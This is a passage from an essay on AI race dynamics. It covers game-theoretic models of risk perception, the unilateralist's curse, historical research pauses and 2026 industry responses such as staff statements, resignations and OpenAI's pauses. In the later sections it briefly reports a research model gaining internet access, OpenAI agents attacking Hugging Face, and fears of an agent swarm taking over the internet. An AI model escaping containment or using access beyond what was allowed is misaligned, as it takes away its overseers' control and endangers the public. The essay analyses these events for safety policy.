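Underestimating the danger by a fifth raises the true risk from 50% to 75%. The leader reaches the floor when *k* falls to about 0.77, and further complacency has no effect.

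Surprisingly, the last column shows that teams that underestimate the danger by a fifth still believe they have a 60% chance of disaster, which is more than the correctly informed teams believe. They know the race is dangerous, but they underestimate how much danger they add by cutting corners, so the follower underestimates the risk of overtaking. Surveys that cover only the overall chance of catastrophe don't measure that belief, and someone who answers 60% may be a more reckless competitor than someone who answers 50%.

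Only the follower's belief about the risk affects the result. Whatever the leader believes, it wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, and the follower's temptation to overtake sets that limit. If the leader's researchers became much more worried and the follower's did not, the leader would be no safer. Evidence that persuades the follower is therefore more useful than evidence that persuades the leader. If China is the follower, it is unfortunate that so little is known about how dangerous the engineers who train its models think the work is.

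### One optimist among several

A race requires rivalry, but people who all want the best for everyone can also cause harm when they disagree about the effects of an action. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can go ahead alone, the most optimistic member tends to decide what happens. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, did so in 1859, and rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

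Suppose a project has a true value of −1, meaning it would do harm. Each actor estimates that value with a normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. That requires an error greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If *N* actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ.

| Number of actors | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
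|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

The project in this example is more likely than not to happen with five actors, even though nobody is selfish or biased and the average estimate is correct.

The spread of opinion can matter as much as the average because only their ratio matters. Halving the spread has the same effect as doubling the average's distance from zero. For the five actors, it would reduce the chance that at least one goes ahead from 58% to 11%. A campaign that made them all more pessimistic by half a unit, lowering their average estimate to −1.5, would reduce the chance to 29%. If the campaign also polarised them, so that the spread rose to 1.5, the chance would still be 58%. The average concern reported in a survey could therefore rise considerably without making a dangerous project less likely.

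Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits these assumptions well, because any developer that has such a model can release it alone.

The curse also applies when any one actor can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If such a treaty is truly worth +1 to everyone, and five governments judge it with the same errors as above, there is a 58% chance that at least one rejects it.

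### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each go ahead with a project alone do so less often. They suggest several ways of following it. People can share their evidence and reasons before deciding. If they can't talk, each can ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, since one person's decision to go ahead makes a difference only in that case. Or they can keep their own opinions but let a law, a vote or an agreed person decide.

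For five actors with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the harmful project goes ahead depends heavily on the method:

| How the group decides | Chance of going ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% |

Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes most of the problem. Setting a higher threshold for acting alone also works, and it requires no communication. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 1. In the example above, this would reduce the chance that one of the four starts the harmful project from 50% to 9%.

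*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as something that affects all actors. This is a fair correction, because actors can largely avoid the curse if they allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic member of the group. The argument is less reassuring for real laboratories, where people may not know how many others could do the same thing, or that those others have already decided against it.

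A harder objection is that conformity would also have stopped some people whose defiance was useful. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance more easily than failures, and that the public might have voted for the leak even if the officials had not. Neither reply fully answers the objection. A norm against acting alone could discourage an AI researcher from reporting a danger as well as from creating one, so the norm makes more sense for releases than for warnings.

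The remedies also depend on independent judgement. AI researchers read the same papers and often work for the same few companies, so they probably share some mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. But the chance that their average estimate is positive rises from 1% to about 10%, because averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who thought the project was bad and never acquired the means. A vote among frontier developers would have that problem.

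### What the loser gets

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only one team wins, but the loser may still get most of the benefit. When *e* = 0.4, a team values a rival's success at 60% of its own. The AI industry has so far had several winners, and developers a few months behind the frontier still attract users. But many people expect AGI to be different, and a team acts on the value of *e* it expects.

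Overestimating the prize is as dangerous as underestimating the risk, and correcting it helps just as much. Suppose the teams still underestimate the danger by a fifth, but come to value a rival's success at 75% of their own. Then *e* is 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, and the risk is 45%. That is lower than the 50% they would face with accurate beliefs about danger and an *e* of 0.4. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the gain from winning.

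Sharing the prize would have a similar effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries deciding when to deploy AGI. Each deploys once AGI is valuable enough to make going first better than going second. If the loser's share of the prize is *S*, that minimum value is proportional to 1/(1 − 2*S*). Guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the prize doubles it, and if the prize is split equally, neither country has a reason to hurry. Governments or companies could try to arrange this through a "windfall clause", an advance promise to share exceptional profits from AI. Military power, the part of the prize that worries governments most, would be much harder to share.

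### When safety improves with time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, and a given amount of safety always slows a team by the same amount. In reality, safety research continues during the race, so a team that waits can become safer without doing anything else.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes the effect of beliefs about danger in its model of a race between three laboratories. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff, it would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. These figures depend on an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project and are not estimates of real risk.

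The laboratories in Gan's model know the danger exactly and still race, because each wants the commercial prize and ignores the harm that its speed does to the others' prospects. Gan removes these two causes in turn, in both orders, and averages the results. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. Better information about the danger would not remove either cause. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not do so either, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

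If all the danger came from running existing models, was the same at every level of capability, and ended once the transition was complete, slower development would only prolong it. Gan assumes instead that the danger grows with capability and that training a stronger model adds further danger. Both assumptions seem reasonable for loss of control, though nobody has measured either.

Teams can also change speed in response to what they see a rival doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when AI gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can keep AI in step with safety without government enforcement. In between, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does what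 it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful than the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, and it reverses that model's conclusion about information. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder when a firm can hide its progress for longer, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, information is dangerous because teams choose once and can't react to each other. The newer result seems more relevant to companies that can speed up or slow down every month, and it supports rules that require laboratories to disclose their internal progress.

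### How fear can make restraint possible

Beliefs about danger can change the kind of game countries are playing. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*, but if either accelerates, each loses some of its payoff to the extra danger. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus its loss from the extra danger.

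Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = ¼, so the gain is ¼ × 8 = 2. If both countries believe the cost is 1, each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a slower race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they believe the cost is 3, neither wants to accelerate alone. But a country that expects the other to accelerate should do the same, since it will bear the cost either way. Greater fear makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the countries also need good reason to trust each other.

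*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* estimates how likely doom must seem before a country no longer wants to build AGI alone. If pausing is worth 0 and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A commenter objected that leaders may value winning far more than this, for instance if they expect AI to let them avoid dying of old age. If they think winning is as good as doom is bad, the threshold is 50%. The argument is still encouraging, because many AI researchers already give at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction.

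In both models, the two countries hold the same beliefs. If instead one country thinks the cost is 3 and the other thinks it is 1, the second accelerates, and the first then does better by accelerating too. Agreement about the danger may matter more than how alarmed either country is.

### Alarm that speeds up a race

Warnings about AI usually convey both that the technology could be catastrophic and that it will be extraordinarily powerful, but rivals may believe only the second claim. Suppose two teams underestimate the danger by a fifth, with *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.4, so that the risk is 75%. A public campaign fully corrects their estimate but also persuades them that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world, which raises *e* to 0.8. The leader's safety is now 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the risk is still 75%. If *e* rose any further, the risk would be higher than before the campaign.

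In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make a bomb of unprecedented power possible, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one. He was still frightened of the weapon, but even more frightened that someone else would have it first, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., that set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

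Tan shows how this can happen even among people who care only about safety. Write *V* for the value of AGI, *I* for the cost of building it and *C* for the cost of a catastrophe, which both countries would suffer. A country thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability *p* and its rival's with probability *r*. If the loser gets nothing, the advantage of going first over going second is

*pV* − *I* + *C*(*p* − *r*).

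When a country thinks it and its rival are equally safe, *p* equals *r* and *C* drops out. A greater catastrophe does not discourage it from going first, because it expects the same risk if its rival does. When it trusts itself more, the last term is positive and grows with *C*. With *V* = 100, *I* = 10, *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.7, the advantage of going first is 80 when *C* is 100 and 170 when *C* is 1,000. The more such a country fears catastrophe, the more it wants to prevent its rival from going first. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and cites statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that justify their companies' work in this way.

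Tan's result depends on somebody deploying AGI at that moment anyway. If the rival would need another six months, waiting would give both sides six more months of safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. It would also matter if the rival might agree to wait. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster is also equally bad for everyone in the 2013 model. Yet the danger restrains the follower there, because the follower can overtake the leader only by being less safe. The trap is therefore most plausible near the end of a close race, between rivals who don't trust each other's precautions and have no way to make a deal.

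*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that safety tests for dangerous capabilities often reveal how capable a model is overall, so developers who see a rival's results could learn that they are behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. It suggests publishing only whether a model has crossed a high threshold, which would give rivals less to react to.

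A little experimental evidence suggests that competition can outweigh danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people in a game with at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

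Players in the 90% group made unsafe moves about as often as those in the 60% group, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so, and tended to do so more when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han planned the comparison between the two groups in advance but looked for the effects of opponents and position only afterwards, so another experiment is needed to confirm those effects. The players were not AI researchers, and their setbacks harmed only themselves. This second limitation makes the main result more striking, since people usually have more reason to avoid a danger they bear alone than one they share. But 60% is already a large risk, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether alarm could change the behaviour of people who start out thinking the risk is tiny.

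### Whose belief decides

Armstrong and colleagues treat each team as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. But in a real laboratory, executives and researchers share the decisions.

The perception model can include this division, again as an addition to the published version. Suppose the follower's executives underestimate the danger by a fifth (*k* = 0.8), its researchers judge it correctly (*k* = 1), and the laboratory acts on a weighted average of the two. With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.4:

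| Weight of the researchers' view | Laboratory's *k* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 75% |
| A quarter | 0.85 | 68% |
| Half | 0.9 | 61% |
| All | 1 | 50% |

Researchers with accurate beliefs but no influence make no difference. Giving them half the say removes more than half of the additional risk that the executives' mistake causes. No one has measured how much say researchers actually have, and it surely varies with the decision. They probably have little influence over whether a company builds a new data centre, but a great deal over whether it treats an odd test result as a warning.

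The unilateralist's curse applies to individual researchers only for some decisions. One researcher can't start a frontier training run alone, because it needs thousands of chips and a manager's approval, so the actors in that case are companies and governments. But one researcher can publish a method, leak a model's weights or describe a secret result to a friend at another laboratory. Anyone who has the information could do this alone, and the most optimistic person who has it may work several levels below anyone who signed a safety framework.

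## What researchers have done when they feared their own work

Scientists tried to restrain their own research long before AI. Physicists kept results secret, and biologists paused experiments. AI researchers have asked for a pause and for the means to slow down, and have urged each other to resign. Only some of these efforts changed what happened in laboratories rather than just what people said.

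| Case | What people wanted | Did anyone stop? | Did people abroad join in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Secrecy about results | Only briefly | No, French physicists published |
| Fission, 1940 | Secrecy about results | Americans stopped publishing but kept working | British physicists did |
| Franck Report, 1945 | A demonstration of the atomic bomb before any attack | No | Not applicable |
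| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A pause in certain experiments | Yes, until there were rules | Yes, in open laboratories |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | A 60-day pause | Yes, for a year | Yes |
| US funding pause, 2014 | A review of risky virus experiments | Yes, where the US government paid | No |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Six months without training stronger models | No | No |
| Statement by AI staff, July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI research | The signatories did not ask anyone to | No sign of it |
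| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Time to make its research safer | Yes, for about two weeks and then 11 days | No sign of it |

### Keeping fission secret

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible, and Szilard feared Germany would build one. He controlled only his own results, so he asked physicists elsewhere to keep theirs secret too. Enrico Fermi of Columbia University thought a bomb unlikely and disliked secrecy, but went along.

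In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results, partly because related American results had already reached the press. In April his team published an estimate that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. This was too high, but it made a chain reaction look possible. The Americans then published as well. The same month, German physicists alerted their army and their education ministry to the possibilities of uranium. One refusal had made everybody else's silence pointless, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

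Szilard had more success in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. He and Fermi found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor, and this time they didn't publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing the American figure might have exposed Bothe's mistake, though historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, since other Germans suspected the impurities and army officials thought purer graphite too expensive.

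Secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to the American work. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Szilard changed what physicists published and may have slowed Germany down, but he never tried to stop the research. In 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb, and the letter encouraged the American government to start work on its own bomb.

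### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the American bomb was nearly ready. A committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a report. They believed that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race and that America's lead would last only a few years. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

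The army, not the scientists, controlled the bomb. A panel of four senior scientists, including Fermi and the laboratory director J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Franck group's forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but it had no visible effect on the decision to use the bomb. Some of the group's members later helped to win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States.

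Joseph Rotblat, whose fear of a German bomb had helped to start the British project, left the American one in late 1944, when he learned that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb. His resignation didn't delay the work. Researchers had far less power by 1945, when factories were using their knowledge, than in 1939, when it was still in their notebooks. Rotblat spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

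### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he dropped the plan.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments because nobody knew whether they were dangerous. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists and many from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, from ordinary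 laboratory practice to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 America's National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded.

As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in every country where they worked openly. The pause didn't extend to the Soviet Union's secret weapons laboratories, which were beginning to use the same methods. The feared epidemics never came, and regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s. Critics have since argued that the pause was unnecessary, but in 1974 nobody knew whether the epidemics would come.

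### Flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Most flu researchers considered the experiments useful for recognising dangerous strains early. Critics feared an accident, or that a terrorist would use the teams' methods to make the virus.

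In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and scientists from China, announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the pause lasted a year. They controlled the work well because few laboratories could do it. But Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both published their results in full during the pause, so it delayed new experiments without keeping those results secret. The researchers had stopped mainly to give governments time and to calm the public, and most still thought the work should continue.

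The American government ordered its own pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories and an appeal from a group of worried scientists. It stopped paying for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This affected 21 projects at first, though the NIH later exempted about half. The pause did not apply to research funded privately or by other governments. It ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review.

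### Why Asilomar held

Supporters of restraint in AI cite the recombinant DNA pause more often than any other example. Researchers acted earlier and gave up more in that case than in the others. They also had several advantages that AI researchers mostly lack.

| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small number of laboratories had the skills and materials | A few companies train frontier models, but anyone can modify open-weight ones |
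| The letter named particular experiments | Many kinds of work can give a general model dangerous abilities |
| Biologists risked losing credit, but little money | Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars depend on continuing |
| Public funders could cut off anyone who broke the rules | Private investors pay for most of the work |
| Better containment let the work resume | No agreed test shows that a much more capable model is safe |
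| Governments were not openly competing | The United States and China are |

Money probably matters most. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded only in 1976. A year later, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were competing with a Harvard team to copy the rat gene for insulin, a valuable medicine. The San Francisco team used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. Competition therefore led to a breach within about two years of Asilomar, even though the rival was in the same country and the rules allowed the work with other materials.

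Asilomar also gave biologists a reason to wait, because they could expect to resume their work within months. AI researchers who stopped until they had solved alignment might wait for decades. A shorter pause with a narrow purpose, such as repairing the isolation of test environments, would be much closer to what the biologists did.

But AI research is easier to pause than biology in one way. Frontier training needs huge data centres, so a handful of executives could stop much of it in a day, whereas Berg had to persuade scientists he had never met. So far, those executives prefer to stop only if their rivals do too.

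### From the 2023 letter to *Pacing the Frontier*

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Fortune (2023) reported that over 1,000 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, had signed it by May. No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, another signatory, launched his own AI company in July. Many signatories were outside the companies and had no control over their computers.

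On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies released the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later reached 1,171. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to "support an international effort" to create "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

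The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. The first 20 people listed all work for American-owned companies. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. On that estimate, the number of signatories equals nearly a quarter of those staff, although not all the signatories are technical.

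The signatories had much more power over their research than the Franck group had over the bomb, but they didn't promise to use it. They asked only for preparations to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, as Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Signing was also fairly safe for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies endorsed the letter. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment beside his signature, saying he wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

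The statement's clearest effect was to make talk of slowing down ordinary in the industry. On the day it came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026)). Three years earlier, most laboratory leaders had ignored or rejected the idea.

Washington did not give the signatories what they asked for. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that by mid-September, after further appeals from chief executives, neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which put him at odds even with President Xi, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). On 29 September the White House published an executive order and its accord with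 industry, which sets no limits on speed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The new incident channel with China is only for exchanging warnings. António Guterres's November call for a global framework on AI risks is closer to what the signatories requested, but the United Nations has no authority over the laboratories.

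### The resignations

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced a post in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also called on colleagues to reconsider their work.

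Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and hadn't seen it compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to. He can therefore attest to what colleagues believed and the atmosphere they worked in, but not to any particular misconduct.

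Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. Current employees then backed him, which is rarer than a resignation. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also considered current models low-risk (the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, September 2026). His estimate is at least twice the 5% median in Grace's 2023 survey, even though it covers only ten years and only extinction.

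About two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many former colleagues were terrified of what they were building. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and did slow down when necessary.

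Neither company clearly changed its conduct because of these departures. Amodei called for a slowdown within a week of Coxon's resignation, but he gave other reasons, and he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. OpenAI had already begun its second pause, and may have been just coming out of it, when Robinson quit. The resignations didn't stop a training run, but they greatly increased public attention, which may affect legislation later.

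### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its research twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted until 1 October.

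According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's frontier training now has no live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. Staff can order a halt, and a central system will stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires a written safety case, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

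These are changes in conduct, and they apply to research before any product exists. They resemble Asilomar on a small scale, since OpenAI stopped for a specific reason and resumed with better containment. No rival is known to have paused with it. OpenAI lost little time, because 11 days is about an eighth of the three-month lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. It may have lost even less, since researchers could turn to other work, as they had when it restricted Astra in August.

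We don't know how much the researchers' own fears contributed. Executives had an obvious reason to act after the summer's incidents, with regulators asking questions. But somebody had to notice that the model had reached the internet and take it seriously. In late September OpenAI also decided to scrap a model, Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson of the news site Transformer thought the decision looked right but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. A company that can stop this quickly can resume just as quickly without anyone outside agreeing to it.

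### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (mid-September 2026) proposes slowing the growth of AI's abilities without halting it. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

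He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable, though researchers could have used a pause in 2023 to develop evaluations and security they later needed.

His plan has three steps:

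1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and deal with the problem of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and by the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is a modest change in conduct, because the evaluators can reveal a broken promise, but Amodei didn't offer them the power to stop a training run.

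Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The essay outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and two principles about speed. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that he suggested letting the government block training or releases, and having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

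A fixed wait slows fast research more than slow research. Suppose no useful work can happen during a three-month wait. A company that takes 12 months to build each generation would then take 15, so it would produce 20% fewer generations. If automation cut the time to one month, the wait would raise it to four, and the company would produce 75% fewer. No company could produce more than four generations a year, however good its AI researchers became. In practice the limit would be looser, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. A company might also split one large advance into several steps, each too small to trigger the wait.

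### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. He had already argued in August that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt rules that suit it (Fortune, 2026). When a bill that Anthropic had drafted began circulating in Congress in October, Sacks objected that its threshold for a frontier model, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, would eventually cover the models of much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

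Anthropic has an interest in a slowdown, since a limit on speed could preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf also wants regulation, but doesn't want Amodei or the industry to design it.

Sacks has a good point about the threshold, because a fixed number covers more companies every year as training runs grow, and a small company would find audits harder to afford. But the wait of 60 to 90 days would most hold back the company with the strongest automated researchers, which may well be Anthropic, and followers who copy its work could catch up during the wait. A company interested only in crushing small competitors would be unlikely to choose that rule. Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's October bill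 was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

The charge is partly right about particular clauses, but it doesn't show that Amodei's fears are false or that slowing down is a bad idea. Congress could accept the wait, raise the threshold and let someone else write the audit rules. By early December it had done none of this, so Amodei's proposals have changed the debate and a little of Anthropic's conduct, but not the law.

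### Whether worried researchers should leave

In October Yoshua Bengio told worried researchers to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that he once minimised the danger himself because he loved the work. He doesn't want to judge those who stay, he writes, but he asks them to think honestly about whether they want to be part of the effort.

He argues that no company or country is ready to build the next systems safely. Benton and Coxon would agree, and Hubinger's remark about superintelligence is partly in line with that view. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who trusts that promise has less reason to leave.

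Bengio's next premise is that safety staff can't slow the race enough from inside, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a safety researcher may even speed up the race. OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but not against a weaker one, because the company resumed training within two weeks.

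He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. The record supports him so far, because no American or European law in force requires permission to start a training run. But this premise also counts against his position, because if no regulator is coming, the people inside are the only ones who can stop a dangerous experiment.

Finally, Bengio says that researchers have somewhere better to go. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have promised it more than $200 million. That would support a few hundred researchers for a year or two, but not several thousand, and it would buy little computing power by the standards of a frontier laboratory. Bengio also has an interest in making this argument, since he is recruiting.

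The best argument for staying assumes that the company will carry on regardless. That is true for most individuals, as Rotblat's resignation showed, but it is less true of the few people who could lead a frontier training run, and it does not hold if many people leave together. A thousand people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and a thousand resignations would certainly delay some of the work.

The case then assumes that a replacement would be less careful. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped because they think they must either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. The assumption is plausible, because someone who takes a job after a public warning about it is probably less worried than the person who left. Suppose an engineer sees ten serious warning signs in a year and would report nine, while her replacement would report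 six. If managers act on two-thirds of reports, her presence leads to two extra repairs a year.

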